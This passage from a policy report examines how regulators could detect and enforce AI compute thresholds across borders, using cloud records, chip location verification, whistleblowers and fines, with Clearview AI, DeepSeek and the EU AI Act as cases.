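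The developer must be able to rebut the presumption easily, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. DeepSeek reported training the 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens, for which the formula for dense models gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the figure to about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek could establish this by describing the model's design.

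A presumption of this kind seems fair if the developer only has to file a safety report as a result, but it is harder to justify as the basis for a criminal charge. It would also do nothing to stop relocation if A's rule covered only training in A. The regulator could presume that a company with offices in A had trained its model there, but a developer that had used chips in B would produce the invoices and escape the rule.

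### What cloud records can show

Cloud companies keep records of their customers' use of chips for billing. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose using such records to detect "compute structuring", meaning splitting or disguising a job to avoid regulation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The cloud company records each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines.
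2. It labels the job "training" if the customer declares it as training or if all three measures exceed set levels. If only some do, it labels the job "potentially training".
3. For each customer, it adds up the labelled jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. It flags the customer for inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a leading model within three to four years.

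For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a step 2 cutoff of 10^24 total operations, so that the pieces of a split run still count.

A developer could add fake activity to disguise its training run as a weather simulation, but it cannot remove the computation that training needs, so the job will still exceed the levels. Using these levels also causes false alarms. If the finished model in the running example gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would perform 10^24 operations daily, and step 2 would label this ordinary chatbot service "potentially training" almost at once. Seferis and Fist accept such errors because they expect only a few companies to need inspection.

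They argue from assumptions about cloud companies and report no measured accuracy. Other researchers have used public records from data centres to test ways of classifying jobs, but Seferis and Fist note that those jobs are not representative of frontier training.

The procedure would also work poorly in the running example. It adds up one customer's jobs, but the developer rents the chips in B and the contractor rents those in C. Nobody would connect their jobs unless cloud companies asked whom their customers were working for, as the American export rule now requires suppliers to do. Someone would also have to combine records from companies that answer to different governments, a problem that Seferis and Fist regard as mainly political.

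Jobs that run at several sites at once are harder to spot. Seferis and Fist expect the sites to exchange data at regular intervals, which would reveal the job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests this sign may be less reliable, because the machines training the public model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

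But varying the timing does not reduce the amount of data sent. If the pretraining in B took place at two sites that exchanged a terabyte every 500 steps, each site would send about 920 terabytes over the run. That much traffic would be conspicuous in a pretraining job, which normally sends out very little, but less so in reinforcement learning, where machines elsewhere may be generating the model's attempts.

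A developer could avoid cloud companies by buying its own chips and spreading them among small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that this would take $31 million of unmonitored hardware for a model above the EU's threshold and $3.8 billion for one above California's. California's threshold is ten times higher, but exceeding it in secret costs over 120 times as much, which suggests that hiding becomes disproportionately expensive for the largest models. Rahman thinks the added cost is unattractive for now, though developers may pay it if regulation becomes a bottleneck. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

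### Developers' reports and employees who contradict them

Regulators still depend heavily on developers' own notices and reports, which the EU and several other governments require. If a developer understates its compute, an employee may be the only person able and willing to say so. Rahman lists whistleblowing among the main countermeasures, alongside chip tracking and forensic accounting.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. In the running example, it would not protect the contractor's engineers in C, who know the most about the reinforcement learning. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act and protects more people, including those who work for contractors and suppliers. But an EU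 court may be unable to help an engineer whose employer in C dismisses her under C's law.

A reward for informants might work better across borders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants, including foreigners, 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI regulator could copy this, but the informant would get nothing if the developer never paid.

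### Locating the chips

A regulator can also try to verify where chips are. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

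A server in Singapore can time a chip's reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be. If a smuggler had taken a chip from Johor to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, its reply would take at least 38 milliseconds, much longer than a reply from Johor needs. The smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip cannot appear closer than it is unless someone extracts its key and uses it on another machine.

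*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require it for advanced chips abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill allows verification through inspections, company statements or location signals. The same article reports that the bill was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill in November 2026. The final text of the defence bill is due in December.

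The chip industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

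Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, raises a sensible objection in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version lists "periodic" inspections as one option, and an owner who can predict an inspection can move the chips back before it happens. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

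Even with location signals, the regulator would still need rental records to find out who had used the chips.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Once a regulator has evidence, it needs a way to make the company obey. Clearview AI, an American company, shows how little a regulator can do without one. Clearview collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces. European authorities found that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or the British version of it.

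| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for not complying with the earlier order |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying |

The EU penalties total €95.7 million, excluding the possible Dutch addition. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation published that April, found that Clearview had paid none of it. According to EDPB's *Facial recognition*, the French authority imposed its second penalty because the company never sent proof that it had obeyed the first order. Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) notes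 that the Dutch authority concluded Clearview had deliberately carried on despite other countries' sanctions.

Some authorities could not deliver their decisions. Greece sent its notice through its consulate in New York, but no representative of Clearview came to receive it. Italy sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission. An Italian commissioner hoped an American judge would then order the company to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. No treaty obliges the United States to enforce such fines. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not begin collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe.

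Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. It has fought its case only in Britain, where a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

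The GDPR covers a company abroad if its data processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. The judges held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law can cover a company whose customers do the monitoring. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

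Clearview has appealed, and the judgment is pending. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three-day hearing in October 2026. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If Britain wins, it will have confirmed its authority over Clearview, but it will have the same difficulty as Greece in collecting the fine.

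Some campaigners and regulators have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and it is investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. noyb, an Austrian digital rights group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in October 2025. If the complaint succeeds, the managers could be arrested when they travel to Europe.

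### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek, a Chinese company with users in Europe, what data its chatbot collected and whether it stored them in China. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, DeepSeek replied within days that it did not operate in Italy, that it had removed its app from the app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*.

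The withdrawal from the app stores stopped most new users from joining, but the app still worked for Italians who had already installed it, according to Digital Watch's *Italy suspends DeepSeek AI app amid data protection concerns*. The website also stayed online, and Romano notes that people who had already registered could still use the service.

Italy's order also did not prevent anyone from downloading DeepSeek's published weights and running the model on another company's servers. This hardly matters to a privacy regulator, since a model running on an Italian server need not send any data to China. But a safety regulator worried about what the model can do would have achieved very little with the same order.

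In October 2026, the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). A government can easily enforce this kind of exclusion because it is the customer.

### From a local representative to exclusion from the market

The table lists the main tools, starting with those that need the most cooperation from the company.

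| Tool | What it depends on | How it can fail | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local representative | The company appoints one | Clearview never did | None on copies that people have already downloaded |
| Fine | The company has assets or income in the country | Greece found nothing to collect | Can punish the publisher, but leaves the copies in use |
| Order to app stores, websites and networks | These intermediaries obey local law | Existing users of DeepSeek's app kept access | Can remove the main download page, but not copies elsewhere |
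| Exclusion from the market | Buyers in the country obey the ban | A company with no customers there loses nothing | Keeps the model out of most commercial products, but not off private computers |

None of these tools can recall weights once other people have copied them, but the regulator can still act against companies at home that run the model for others. This is more useful for large models than for small ones. The finished model in the running example would need 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights, so most people would have to rely on a hosting company. Anyone with a good laptop can run a much smaller model without one. A regulator that wants to keep a dangerous model's weights private has to act before the developer publishes them.

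### The European Commission's new powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, including information about the training compute. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

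The Commission can use these powers without entering a data centre abroad. It can also fine a provider for refusing to supply information or giving misleading answers, without first proving how much compute the provider used. This gives it much of the benefit of a presumption like the one in section 295, if the company has something to lose in the EU.

The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers so far. Four months would be a short time for such a case, because the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine.

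### One developer with European customers and one without

Suppose a developer in country B has an annual worldwide turnover of €2 billion, including €300 million from customers in the EU. The Commission could fine it up to €60 million, a fifth of its annual EU turnover. The developer would probably pay, because otherwise it could lose the whole EU market, and an authority in the EU might be able to seize what European customers owed it.

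In a small example of this kind of case, Italy's Garante fined Character.AI, an American chatbot service open to Italian users, €158,000 in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. One violation was that the company was late in appointing a representative in the EU, whereas Clearview has never appointed one.

The second developer has no European customers or assets. If the Commission fined it €60 million, the fine would probably go uncollected, as with Clearview. But the AI Act would rarely lead to such a fine, because its duties on models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. The GDPR covers a company abroad that monitors people in the EU even if it sells nothing there, so data protection authorities can impose fines they cannot collect. The AI Act covers fewer companies but is more likely to make them comply.

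A developer that gives its weights away is an exception, because it can be subject to the AI Act without earning anything in the EU. South Korea could have a similar problem with a foreign company that affects its market without selling in it. The United States can instead pressure the company's home government, as it has threatened to do with countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, but few other states have that much influence.
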